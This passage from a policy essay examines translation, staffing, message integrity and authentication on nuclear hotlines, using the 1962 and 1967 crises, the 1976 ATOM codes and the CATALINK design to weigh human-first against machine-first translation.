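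At a workshop in November 2024, a participant who had worked at the American National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center discussed efforts there to use AI tools to monitor threats and improve translation (Steins, 2025, *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*). The Center handles arms-control notifications, and this is not evidence that anyone uses AI on the presidential link. But if a translation tool performs well on routine notifications, someone will eventually suggest it for the hotline.

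### How many translators a channel needs

Staffing one translator post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, illness and courses use a fifth of their paid time, each person covers 32 hours and the post needs about 5.3 people.

| Cover | Hours to fill each week | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| One translator at all times, ignoring leave and training | 168 | 4.2 |
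| One translator at all times | 168 | 5.3 |
| Two translators at all times | 336 | 10.5 |
| Two each for Russian, Chinese and Korean | 1,008 | 31.5 |

*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports six teams of two at the Pentagon terminal, with one translator in each team. At 32 hours each, the six translators cover 192 hours a week, which leaves three spare shifts. If one resigns, the other five cover 160 hours, one shift too few. This estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because Bell's translators did much of their training on shift. If leave and courses took only a tenth of their time, 4.7 people could fill the post, but six would still be too few to put two translators on every shift.

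Nordin's teams at the Pentagon had two translators, one an officer and one enlisted, as well as the communicator. Restoring the second translator would mean hiring about five more people. Bell mentioned in passing that an interpreter cost $200 a day, and at that 2009 rate, covering three shifts a day for a year would cost $219,000. Salaries, security clearances and training might raise that several times over, but the total would still be trivial in a defence budget. Keeping the reviewer on call at home would be cheaper, but the second reading would then have to wait until the reviewer reached a secure terminal.

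Chinese is the obvious next language for Washington, but there is no public account of who translates on the 1998 link to Beijing or how many translators it has. A Chinese team on the Pentagon model would need five or six people to keep one on each shift, or about eleven to keep two. Most English speakers take longer to learn Chinese or Korean than Russian. People who grew up speaking Chinese or Korean may have relatives abroad, which can slow their security clearances.

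Keeping translators skilled is harder than finding them. Bell remarked that interpreters who sit waiting for a call lose their language skills. The Moscow team gets fresh Russian to practice on because the other side sends test messages all day. Washington has no known link to Pyongyang that would supply similar messages in Korean, so a Korean team would have to write its own. It would also need to read a lot of North Korean official prose, because the vocabulary differs from Seoul's.

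A full Urdu team would make little sense for Washington, because Pakistani leaders can write in English and would probably never send a message in Urdu. A list of cleared Urdu and Hindi linguists, with one always on call, would be enough if a leader did write in either language. Korean needs more cover, since a message from Pyongyang may well come only in Korean, but round-the-clock shifts are hard to justify without a link. Until there is one, it might be enough to have one translator on duty in working hours and one on call at other times.

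Even a smaller government such as Britain's needs as many people as the United States to keep one Russian translator on duty, because both must cover the same number of hours each week. Several languages can share a room, communicators and equipment, but each needs its own translators.

### Making sure the translator sees the real message

A translator can only translate the text in front of them. If an intruder has removed the word "not" from the Russian text on the screen, even an excellent translator will produce English with the wrong meaning, and a second translator reading the same screen will confirm the translation.

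Encryption protects the channel less than people often assume. From 1963 the hotline used one-time tapes, each with a long string of random bits. The sender's machine flipped each bit of the message where the tape had a 1 and left it alone where the tape had a 0. The receiver's machine used an identical tape to flip the same bits back. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which delivered them to the terminal. The operators destroyed each tape after use. The cipher machines were Norwegian and sold on the open market for about $1,000 each, so neither side had to reveal its own secret methods.

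Anyone who intercepts such a message without the tape learns nothing from it, but someone who can alter the signal can change the message without being able to read it. If they flip one bit of the encrypted text, the same bit comes out flipped when the recipient decrypts it. In the code that computers use for English letters, *t* is 01110100 and *w* is 01110111, so only the last two bits differ. An attacker who guessed where the word "not" stood could flip those two bits and turn "our submarines are not moving" into "our submarines are now moving". Cryptographers call such a cipher malleable. *New White Paper* (Bellovin, 2025) quotes the cryptographer Jon Callas making this criticism of one-time pads, as ciphers of this kind are called.

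The remedy is an authentication tag. The sender's machine calculates a short code from the whole message and a secret key, and the recipient's machine repeats the calculation. If even one letter has changed, the two results won't match. Many modern ciphers encrypt the text and produce the tag together. A government should insist on one of these, and should ask for a repeat when a tag fails, just as it would for a gap in the text.

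The tag's protection ends when the recipient's machine decrypts the message. The text then passes through the software that displays, stores and forwards it, which on the Moscow link has included commercial e-mail software since 2008. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network without human help, so good software defences alone are a weak basis for trusting the words on a screen.

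A safer terminal would have no internet connection, office programs or automatic updates. A printer attached directly to the decrypting device would print the original before any other computer handled it, and the translator would work from that printout. A second linguist could read a copy that another terminal had decrypted and printed. The Americans already have a backup terminal inside Raven Rock Mountain and another at the White House, so they could compare copies by fax or by reading the key sentences over a secure line. Terminals running the same software might share the same fault, which is a good reason to build the second one differently.

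Isolation can make it harder for translators to reach the reference works they need, as Bell knew well. He had asked for wider access to Russian websites. Soon after he took over, the network security office called to warn that somebody in his office was spending a lot of time on such sites, including late at night. As the filters grew stricter, they sometimes blocked the Russian search engine Yandex and the dictionary site Multitran. Bell eventually got an internet connection separate from the government network.

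That arrangement still makes sense, because nothing passes between the two machines except what the translator reads and types. But search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, so a translator who looks up a word on the research machine could end up relying on an AI intermediary. Offline dictionaries and a large stored collection of official texts would meet most needs while avoiding that problem and keeping outsiders from seeing what the translators look up.

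Paper records also give investigators evidence. The 1980s equipment came with printers because the two governments wanted record copies of what their operators said to each other. A log kept under the rule should hold the printed original, the translator's first draft, any error the AI checker listed and the translator's decision on it, each with a name and a time. It should go to a different office from the one that runs the terminal, on paper or on discs that nobody can overwrite, so that someone who corrupts the terminal cannot also alter the log. Presidential messages are secret enough that Bell would not confirm whether any president had used the link, so only a few cleared people could ever read such a log, but even one person reviewing it once a year would be better than nobody.

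### CATALINK, a deliberately simple hotline

CATALINK is based on the view that ordinary computers have too many parts for anyone to trust. Eric Grosse, formerly head of security and privacy engineering at Google, suggested the idea at a workshop at Stanford in January 2019, and the Nautilus Institute and its partners published a design in May 2020. The Institute for Security and Technology now runs the project. In the podcast *Security Through Simplicity*, Grosse (2020) said the design has to resist attackers with large resources and be simple enough for suspicious rivals to inspect and adopt.

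The user's device is the Puck, a small computer that encrypts and sends short text messages. Its designers also considered images and voice, but they rejected video because it needs a lot of data and because people from different cultures can misread each other's body language. The 2020 specification gives the Puck one gigabyte of memory, sockets for a screen and a keyboard, and a 12-volt supply so that a battery or generator can run it. Its processor uses an open design that any country can make in its own factories. The core operating system, seL4, comes with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

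Once the Puck has encrypted a message, a second component, the Broker, chooses a route for it. The route might be a commercial network, a satellite, or CATALINK's own fallback, a worldwide mesh network called the Resilient Omni-Frequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS). In a mesh network every relay can pass traffic to several others, so a message can still get through after some relays have failed. The designers favoured relays on ships. They wanted the relays to run all the time and carry a constant stream of encrypted traffic, so that an eavesdropper couldn't tell when a leader had sent a real message.

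No two leaders could use the system until their representatives had met and exchanged encryption keys in person. Each pair needs its own keys, and nine nuclear-armed states make 36 possible pairs. Exchanging keys in person is good for security because no company or third country handles them, but the governments least likely to meet, such as those in Washington and Pyongyang, would find the system hardest to set up. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, each state would build its own devices from parts bought from suppliers it trusts. A leader could write to one counterpart or several.

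The Nautilus Institute estimated that it would take about ten minutes to start a Puck, type, send and decrypt a message, and make a first human translation, if the recipient's operator was ready. The sender gets a receipt only when the other Puck has decrypted the text. For the most predictable situations, each pair of governments could store pre-agreed messages in both languages, much like the 1976 notices. They could also agree on distress codes for a sender to use if it thinks the system is compromised.

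The design's quality requirement is the part most relevant to a rule about AI intermediaries. Messages must arrive with no missing words, misspellings or translation errors of the kind that smartphones introduce when they "auto-correct". The designers wrote this in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and they clearly wanted the machine not to change the words. A frontier language model would not fit in a gigabyte of memory, but a small translation program would. Users are also supposed to know what every line of code does, which is better protection because nobody can understand a neural network that fully.

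But CATALINK doesn't control what happens to a message outside the Puck. The institute lets each state connect the device to whatever national systems it likes. If an aide plugs the Puck into an office computer that offers to summarise everything it receives, the provably correct code protects the message only until it reaches that computer. A government that bought the device would therefore still need the full-text rule.

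The project has also moved slowly. The 2020 plan allowed a year and $10–12 million for a prototype Puck, and two years and about $18–22 million for the network. More than six years later, n2vi's *hotline*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the public code as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages and is "a long way from a product". In a joint statement with the institute, the European Leadership Network said the project had gone beyond the conceptual stage and was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Both descriptions can be true, since a government can evaluate a design long before anyone could rely on the device.

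No nuclear-armed state has publicly committed to using CATALINK. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), Switzerland and Germany back the project politically and financially, and the team is still looking for more state supporters. For now, CATALINK is more useful as a set of practices to copy than as a product. A nuclear-armed state could adopt the simple terminal, the keys exchanged in person and the ban on automatic correction for its existing links without waiting for the other eight to agree.

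### Proving who sent the message

A forged message could do as much harm as a mistranslated one, and AI has made some kinds of forgery much easier. Deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or face, can now be used to hold a conversation. Steins cites a fake video of the mayor of Kyiv and fake video calls to European officials as early warnings.

Hoaxes don't always need AI. The Institute for Security and Technology recalls that a Russian prankster posing as the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, got through to Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland. The institute lists the call as a deepfake, but a good mimic could have done the same, and the main failure was that a stranger's call reached a president. A rule that staff ring back on a number they already have would help more than better detection of synthetic speech.

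A written hotline is largely immune to forged voices, which is another advantage of text. But an attacker could disable the link and then telephone, in a perfect copy of a familiar voice, to say that the line is down and the president wishes to talk. Personal acquaintance used to help guard against this. When Bell once placed a call to Moscow, he recognised the officer who answered and greeted him by first name and patronymic. Such familiarity builds trust, but an attacker using a cloned voice could also learn a patronymic.

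| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys exchanged in person | The message came from a machine that holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way | Anyone who controls that machine can use the key |
| Password and a physical security key | Someone with both was at the terminal | They may be acting under threat |
| Release by two people | No one person sent it alone | A forged order could deceive both |
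| Call-back on a known number | The call reached the right office | It depends on a telephone network |
| Fingerprint or iris scan | A particular person was at the device | It does not show that they approved the text |
| Voice or face on a call | Very little by itself | AI can imitate both |

Steins recommends biometric checks, which identify people by their bodies. He rates iris and retina scans high on security and low on the risk of misuse, but voiceprints only medium on security and high on the risk of misuse. He concedes that leaders might find the checks intrusive and that rival governments might struggle to make their systems work together.

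A more basic problem is who compares the scan. If the sender's own machine does it, the recipient has to trust that machine, and the scan adds little security beyond the key already stored there. If the recipient does it, Xi Jinping would have to give Washington a record of his irises or fingerprints, which seems very unlikely. A government can replace a stolen key the same afternoon, but it can't replace its leader's irises or fingerprints. A scan would also fail if a leader had been injured or killed and the successor had never enrolled.

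So biometrics are best used only within a government, as one way for a leader to unlock their own device. Between governments, keys exchanged in person are more reliable and less awkward. CATALINK's design uses such keys, and adds a password and a physical security key to identify the operator. Participants in the institute's February 2026 workshop in Geneva wanted cryptographic proof at every stage. The White House should attach such a proof when the president approves a reply, so that the Pentagon no longer has to rely on a voice on the telephone to confirm the approval.

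Nothing in the table shows that a message is true or that the president has understood it. There is a small danger that a green tick next to the sender's name will make people trust the English translation below it more. The terminal should attach the tick to the original and leave the translation unmarked.

### Drills, and signs that the channel is decaying

A channel that carries a real message only every few years can fail without anyone noticing. One speaker at the workshop behind the CATALINK design said, "You send one packet every five years, but it had better get there." The workshop's report also compares an unused network to a fire engine that never leaves its station.

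Hourly tests deal with much of this. They caught the physical failures of the early years, when a Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. The American ground station for the satellite link has an availability target of more than 99.97%, which allows about two and a half hours of failure a year, so testing every hour is about right.

Test messages taken from poems and geography books show that the circuit works and that the translator can read Russian. They do not test whether the translator would spot an ambiguous order to a naval commander, because neither government wants to send the other anything that looks like a threat. Each side has to practise with such messages separately, on a terminal with no connection to the real link. The messages should be as hard as the collision letter, and some should contain traps, such as a line altered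 after decryption, a tag that fails, or a list of errors from the AI checker that leaves out the one that matters. A team could also run exercises without warning, such as ringing the reserve translator at three in the morning or switching off the AI checker halfway through a message.

The results are only useful if someone compares them from year to year. If the reserve translator took twenty minutes to answer last year and fifty this year, the cover is getting worse even though every shift is assigned. A translator who accepts every correction the AI checker proposes has probably stopped reading closely, and one who rejects them all may have stopped looking at them. Other warning signs include shifts filled by overtime, test translations that nobody reviews for a week, a backup terminal whose keys have expired, and a post left vacant because the link has been quiet. A software update that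 adds a translation button should count as a fault until someone removes the button.

Drills also have to include the people who would decide how to respond. The Nautilus Institute wants regular rehearsals for senior decision-makers as well as operators, and it suggests that governments agree on how quickly each should answer, since a long silence can alarm the sender. In a simple White House rehearsal, an officer could bring the president a page of Russian, an English translation and a note that one phrase has two meanings, and the president would have to decide what to ask. A president who first sees such a page during a real alert may start by asking someone to summarize it.

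## How much time human translation costs

A president who asks for a summary during an alert and an official who wants AI to translate hotline messages are both trying to save time. Judging by declassified records, they would save a few minutes out of an hour or more in most crises, because leaders spend far longer deciding what to say than translators spend translating the other side's messages.

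### Twelve hours in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the long letter in which Khrushchev first offered a way out took about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it, encrypted the English and telegraphed it in four parts. The State Department received the first part at about 6 p.m. and the last at about 9 p.m.

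Translation took a fairly small part of this time. The letter ran to nearly 3,000 words, and the embassy's telegram is timed at 7 p.m. in Moscow, a little over two hours after the letter arrived, although staff may have still been translating the later pages. Most of the other nine hours or so went on enciphering, transmitting and deciphering. It isn't clear how long each step took, but carrying the finished pages to the White House presumably added little. Traffic in the other direction was no better. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that a Western Union messenger on a bicycle collected his coded cables to Moscow from the embassy.

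The hotline removed nearly all of those nine hours, but messages still had to be translated. E-mail has since cut transmission to seconds, so translation now makes up a larger share of the total delay, which is much shorter than before.

A current AI model could translate a letter as long as Khrushchev's, at 3,000 words, in about a minute. Even with a careful human review, the president would probably have the text an hour sooner. Most hotline messages are much shorter.

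### The hotline in June 1967

The best evidence comes from the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the only crisis for which the hotline messages are readily available. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts 19 messages between Kosygin and Johnson, plus a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the Americans repeated over the hotline. None was longer than 500 words. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words in Russian and the American ones 167 in English. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page about an American ship that Israel attacked that week, lists nine messages from Moscow and eleven from Washington.

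American staff typed times on their copies of the messages. For each Soviet message, they noted when the Russian text arrived, when someone made a sight translation and when Johnson received it. For each reply, they noted when he approved it and when the operators sent it. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives these times for several messages, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints others. Subtracting each time from the next gives the following intervals.

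| Soviet message received (Washington time) | Sight translation (minutes) | Reaching Johnson | Deciding and drafting | Sending the approved reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June, 7:59 a.m. | 6 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 6 June, 5:43 a.m. | 7 | 0 | 253 | 18 |
| 6 June, 6:10 p.m. | 2 | 3 | 90 | 38 |
| 7 June, 8:23 a.m. | 6 | 5 | 146 | 18 |
| 8 June, 10:15 a.m. | 13 | 3 | 64 | 26 |
| 8 June, 12:23 p.m. | 2 | 5 | 186 | 22 |
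| 10 June, 8:52 a.m. | 8 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 June, 9:52 a.m. | 8 | 5 | 45 | 8 |
| 10 June, 11:34 a.m. | 6 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 39 | 852 | 153 |

Translation took 58 of the 1,102 minutes, or about 5%, while deciding and drafting took 77%. Sending a reply that Johnson had already approved took 17 minutes on average, nearly three times as long as translating the message it answered.

These totals slightly understate translation's share of the time, because some of the replies weren't urgent. One that took 186 minutes to decide and draft was a two-sentence note of thanks. A fairer test is the morning of 10 June, when Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. The State Department record for that morning has three Soviet messages and three replies, and translation took 22 of the 137 minutes, or 16%. In the last exchange it took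 6 of the 24 minutes, so an AI system that translated instantly and perfectly would have cut that exchange to 18 minutes.

But Johnson was working from quick versions. For six of the nine messages, the record also gives times for a rough written translation and a final, official one. The rough version followed between two and 15 minutes after Johnson received the message. The official one took between 23 minutes and just over two hours, and on both 5 June and 8 June he approved a reply before the official version was ready. Requiring the president to wait for the official translation would have caused long delays, but waiting for the rough written one would usually have added less than five minutes.

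The decision took so long partly because a group was making it. McGeorge Bundy, who helped manage the crisis for Johnson, remembered the meetings as "pretty frenetic, with drafts, redrafts, and more redrafts", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's reprint. An AI system could save far more time by drafting than by translating, which will make AI drafting tempting even though it is riskier. But some of the redrafting was useful, because advisers often discover that they disagree when they argue over a sentence.

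Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes the 25 minutes after Kosygin's threat reached Johnson. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the room and checked the Russian original to make sure the words "including military" were there. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, tried to find out through friendly embassies in Damascus whether the Israelis were still advancing. The group worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down, but Johnson sent a calm one. Thompson's check took no extra time because the others were busy while he read. A second human reading can usually overlap with the discussion, as long as the original is in the room.

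A decade later, the U.S. Department of Defense estimated that translating an official message took roughly ten minutes. This fits the 1967 record, when messages reached Johnson an average of just under 11 minutes after they arrived. The department also estimated that a short urgent message could be sent in five minutes, but that was a best case. It assumed two or three sentences that the president had approved during an emergency conference call about a possible nuclear attack. In 1967, only the final reply, on 10 June, went out that fast.

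### Delays that no translator could have prevented

The longest waits that week were on the Soviet side. On 6 June Johnson's message reached the Moscow terminal at 10:43 a.m. Washington time, and Kosygin's answer left at 6:07 p.m., almost seven and a half hours later. Meanwhile, Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, had agreed to a simple ceasefire. Moscow had also wanted Israeli troops to withdraw, and Thompson told Davis that the Americans would probably have accepted a ceasefire that included withdrawal.

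Simon and Simon attribute much of the trouble to slow communication between Moscow and its mission in New York. They also find that Moscow sent Kosygin's earlier message of 6 June about ten hours after the end of the leadership meeting that presumably settled it. The Soviet leaders could reach the White House faster than they could reach their own ambassador, and a faster translator in Washington or Moscow wouldn't have changed that.

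On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. He approved the message at 11:00 a.m., and it arrived in Moscow at 11:24. But the commander of the Sixth Fleet had ordered the aircraft back at 10:40, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's documents, so the news was 44 minutes out of date before any Soviet translator saw it. Thompson still called this a very successful use of the hotline and said that it made a big impression on the Russians.

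Sometimes the other side doesn't answer. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. The two countries' defence chiefs did not hold another call until April 2024, more than fourteen months later, by which time China had a different defence minister.

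The China specialist Carla Freeman has pointed out that Beijing can take days to answer even when it wants to talk. A Chinese defence minister has little authority to improvise with a foreign counterpart, and on a sensitive subject almost everyone waits for guidance from the party leadership. The balloon call was on a defence ministers' line, so it is only indirect evidence about the leaders' own link. Xi can decide for himself whether to answer the president, but he would still want to know what his armed forces had done, and they might be slow to tell him. If his reply takes two days, saving fifteen minutes on translation makes very little difference.

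### A timing table for a 250-word message

The Chinese leader's letter about the collision, which contains the ambiguous word *chǔzhì*, is about 250 words long in English. How soon the president could read it depends on which version of the rule the White House follows. The estimates below are based on a few measured times and several guesses.

The measured times come from Kosygin's message on the morning of 8 June 1967, which is about 200 words long in English. The sight translation was ready 13 minutes after the message arrived, and the rough written version after 19. If time grows in proportion to length, a 250-word message would take 16 minutes for the sight translation and 24 for the rough written version. Delivery to the president takes four minutes, the 1967 average. These estimates assume that Chinese takes no longer than Russian and that two linguists are at the terminal when the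 message arrives.

The other figures are guesses. A second linguist, who read the Chinese while the first was translating, needs five minutes to compare the two texts. An AI checker lists possible errors in one minute, and the translator spends three minutes dealing with them. A machine translation takes one minute, and a person needs eight minutes to check it against the Chinese.

| Minutes after the message arrives | Human-only | Human-first | Machine-first |
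|---|---|---|---|
| Written English exists | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Someone has finished checking it | 29 | 28 | 9 |
| The president has the checked text | 33 | 32 | 13 |

On these numbers, having a machine translate first saves about 20 minutes. That is a real difference, but two changes would shrink it. The president could hear the whole letter as a sight translation 20 minutes after it arrived, and get the written text later. That is seven minutes later than the machine-first text. The person reviewing the machine translation could also, as a precaution, read the Chinese before the English. If that takes five minutes, the machine-first text is ready after 18 minutes, two minutes before the president has heard the whole letter.

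A lack of staff would cause more delay than the choice of version. If the only available linguist is at home and needs 20 minutes to reach a secure terminal, the president waits longer under all three versions, because even a machine-first rule requires a person to review the translation. A government that bought translation software to send its linguists home at night would save almost no time overall.

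Machine translation saves almost no time on short messages. Kosygin's message on the evening of 6 June 1967 is about 55 words long in English. A translator had translated it two minutes after it arrived, and Johnson received it three minutes later. A machine would have been faster, but someone would still have needed a minute or two to check the translation.

All of these estimates could be wrong by several minutes. A government could easily replace them with measurements by timing its own translators on a dozen practice letters, some of them at three in the morning.

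### When the minutes matter

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take ten or fifteen minutes. The president gets only part of that time, because sensors have to detect the launch, officers have to decide whether the alarm is real, and the armed forces need time to carry out any order before the warheads arrive. By common estimates, the president has about ten minutes to decide, and less for the newest missiles.

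None of the three versions can give the president a checked translation of a 250-word letter within ten minutes. The human-first text would arrive after 32 minutes, about when the warheads would land, and the machine-first text after 13. Only a raw machine translation or a sight translation of a very short message is fast enough, so the emergency exception sends the president an unchecked machine translation while a linguist reads the original aloud. If the message is two or three sentences long, the linguist should be able to confirm or correct the machine translation within a few minutes.

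It is less clear how much a message could achieve at that point. A government that had launched a surprise attack could also write "we have launched nothing," so the president would have to choose between believing the message and believing the radar. A message would be more persuasive if it explained a single launch or gave details that the radar could confirm, such as where the missile would land.

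Ideally, the explanation would arrive before the alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert went all the way to Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the delay that mattered was inside the Russian government, which never passed the notice to the radar crews.

Twenty minutes might matter in crises that fall between missile warnings and ordinary diplomacy, such as an ultimatum that expires in an hour or a confrontation in which aircraft are already approaching each other. The collision letter is less urgent than it sounds. Further Chinese ships are due within three hours, so a human-first translation would take less than a fifth of that time and a machine-first one about a fourteenth. Either would leave the president more than two hours, but a wrong reading of *chǔzhì* could waste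 all of that time.

Translation time hardly mattered for most of the 1967 war. It would hardly have mattered in 1962 either if the embassy could have sent Khrushchev's message in Russian straight to translators in Washington, because Kennedy spent the next day arguing with his advisers about how to answer.

Translation delays accumulate over a crisis. If human translation adds 15 minutes to each message, an exchange of six messages takes an hour and a half longer. That delay would have been serious on the morning of 10 June 1967, when the last reply left Washington just over three hours after Kosygin's first message arrived. Keeping messages short would reduce the delay, and both leaders could agree to do this in peacetime. A sender can also put the most urgent sentence first, so that the translator reaches it within a minute.

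### Six codes from 1976

Messages take the least time to translate when both sides have translated them years in advance, as with the six notices in the 1976 protocol. American and Soviet negotiators signed the protocol in Geneva on 30 September 1976, and it took effect six months later. It was meant to speed up notifications the two governments had promised each other in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The U.S. Department of Defense attached the protocol's full text to its 1977 paper.

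| Code | Situation | What the stored text adds |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation | Details will follow |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Asks for urgent clarification and promises more information |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something is interfering with warning systems or their communications | Asks for urgent clarification and promises more information |
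| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone off course after a failed launch | Details will follow |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident; the sender may misread the recipient's actions | Asks for urgent clarification and promises more information |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident; the recipient may misread the sender's actions | Details will follow |

Suppose a Russian test missile with no warhead veers out over the Arctic towards North America. Officials in Moscow decide that Washington could mistake it for an attack, and their operator sends "ATOM 444". The American operator opens the stored English text. It says that the launch failed, that the missile "is not carrying a nuclear weapon", and that its path has gone or may go beyond Russian territory. It adds that the notice is meant to prevent a misunderstanding.

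Nobody has to draft, translate or check anything, so the whole step could take a minute or two. The English and Russian versions of the protocol are equally authentic, so neither government can later say that the other mistranslated it. The numbers also make errors easy to catch, whether or not anyone intended this. Each number is one digit repeated three times, so if a single digit is wrong and 444 becomes 445, the result isn't on the list and the operator knows to ask for a repeat.

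After a 222, 333 or 555, the recipient must urgently send whatever relevant information it has. After the other three, it sends what it thinks necessary. Either way, the next message is ordinary prose in the sender's language, which a translator must then translate. In the missile example, the president would know within a minute or two that Russia described the launch as an accident, but would have to wait for the missile's type, course and likely point of impact.

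### What a modern list could include

The most obvious weakness of the 1976 codes is that they have no blanks to fill in. Numbers hardly need translating. If the stored text for a failed launch had spaces for a time, a launch site and an impact area in latitude and longitude, the operator could send these with the code. Blanks would bring back some risk of error, because a wrong digit in a latitude looks just like a right one. The sender could give each number twice, and a few lines of ordinary code in the recipient's software, with no AI, could reject any pair that did not match.

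The list also predates most of today's dangers. Steins has suggested a preset code for "No launch detected", and other entries could cover situations that leave leaders little time to write. The following examples are invented.

| Agreed text | Blanks |
|---|---|
| The launch your sensors can see is a test or a space launch. It carries no weapon. | Site, time, expected impact area |
| One of our warning satellites or radars has failed. We do not know why, and we have not raised our alert level. | System, time |
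| A recording or statement in our leader's name is false. | Time it appeared |
| One of our uncrewed vehicles is not responding to our commands. | Type, position, course |
| We have received your message and will answer by the time stated. | Message number, time |

The false-recording code would have been useful in May 2025, when fake audio of a Pakistani nuclear alert spread. The last entry may be the one leaders would use most, because a long silence is frightening. A government that has promised an answer by four o'clock can spend the time before then thinking.

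A list should stay short, perhaps a dozen entries, because an operator has to find the right one under pressure. Each pair of governments would also have to agree on the wording in both languages. This could take months, but before a crisis negotiators have time to resolve disagreements, such as how to say "alert level" in Chinese.

Codes cannot express a condition, a doubt or an offer that nobody foresaw. A good list could have covered the position, the time, the number of sailors missing and the request to keep ten miles away in the collision letter, but not its most important sentence, which said what the Chinese leader had authorised the commander to do. An official whose situation almost fits a code may also send the nearest one and mislead the recipient. A Russian officer who did not yet know whether the stray missile was armed might still be tempted to send ATOM 444, because the list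 has no code for "we are not sure".

An attacker could also send a false code, such as "ATOM 444" a minute before launching a hundred missiles. A quick message gives the president an explanation to check against the radar. A single missile heading for empty ocean would support that explanation, but a hundred missiles would not.

### Whether slowness is useful

The hotline's designers wanted some delay. Simon and Simon explain that the designers chose text partly because it was a "cooler medium" than the telephone. If delay calms a crisis, the extra twenty minutes for human translation might be a benefit.

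The president would not know what the message said while people translated it. That delay would be hard to defend as a cooling-off period, because the White House could get the translation quickly and then wait on purpose.

The 1967 record supports a deliberate pause. On 10 June the hotline was faster than some of the channels that could have told each side what the other intended. According to Simon and Simon, Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, was told to sound out Raymond Garthoff of the State Department about what would happen if the Soviet Union intervened. They met over lunch, too late to affect anything. If the morning's messages had gone badly, Moscow would have decided whether to intervene before receiving Sedov's report.

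Messages can also cross in transit. Johnson's first reply that morning left Washington at 9:39, and Kosygin's second message left Moscow at 9:44. Five minutes was hardly long enough to receive the reply, translate it and write an answer, so Kosygin had almost certainly written his message without reading Johnson's. An American who took it for an answer would have thought that Kosygin had ignored everything Johnson said. With faster translation in Washington, the same mistake would have happened a few minutes sooner. It would have helped if each message had begun with the number of the last one its author had read.

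## Whether officials would go round the channel

All these timings assume that leaders write to each other over the protected channel and that their staff wait for the translator. But a president can telephone instead, and an aide can photograph a Russian message and get an English translation from a chatbot in seconds.

A bypass can take three forms. Leaders or officials can leave the channel for a phone call, a messaging app, a public post or an envoy. They can stay on the channel but paste its text into an AI tool. Or they can formally obey the rule, with the full translation in the leader's folder, while the leader reads only an adviser's AI-written brief. The model clause for the human-first rule would handle some of these better than others.

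| Bypass | How far the clause reaches | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the channel | It covers a leader's message "by any route", including a text message | It cannot supply an original if nobody wrote one, and it does not bind the other leader |
| Pasting the text into an AI tool | With one added sentence, it forbids this for everyone who handles the message | Nobody can see what an aide does on a private phone |
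| Reading only an AI-written brief | It puts the full text in front of the president first and makes staff label AI's contribution | It cannot make the president read |

The clause as drafted stops an AI summary from reaching the president first, but it doesn't plainly forbid an aide from pasting the finished English translation into a chatbot afterwards. It needs an added sentence, which could read: "No one shall enter any part of a message into an AI system that the President has not approved for this channel."

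### Leaving a channel that works

The clearest case of senior officials bypassing a working secure system happened inside one government. On 15 March 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the timing and weapons of air strikes in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including the vice-president, the secretary of state and a journalist the national security adviser had invited by mistake. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth sent the information from a personal phone two to four hours before the strikes, in breach of a department instruction (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025).

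Hegseth had a secure line. He spent that day in a secure room at his residence with two aides, one of them a communicator whose job was to connect him with other senior officials. According to the inspectors, he could have sent the same updates from that room by approved means. He declined an interview, so his reasons are unknown, but an obvious attraction of the chat was that his colleagues were already in it.

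Hegseth's spokesman called the inspectors' report a "TOTAL exoneration", which Defense One (2025) disputed. The inspectors accepted that a defence secretary may decide what counts as secret, but concluded that he had broken the messaging rule. He may have done so more than once. News From The States reported that eight officials told the inspectors Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business.

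Two problems with the chat would matter on a hotline. Some of the messages had been deleted automatically, so the inspectors had to rely partly on a transcript that the journalist's magazine had published. The strike times in the chat also went out of date. Hegseth posted them at 11:44 a.m., and at 12:55 p.m. the commander of the operation emailed new ones over the classified network, so anyone who had read only the chat would have had the old schedule.

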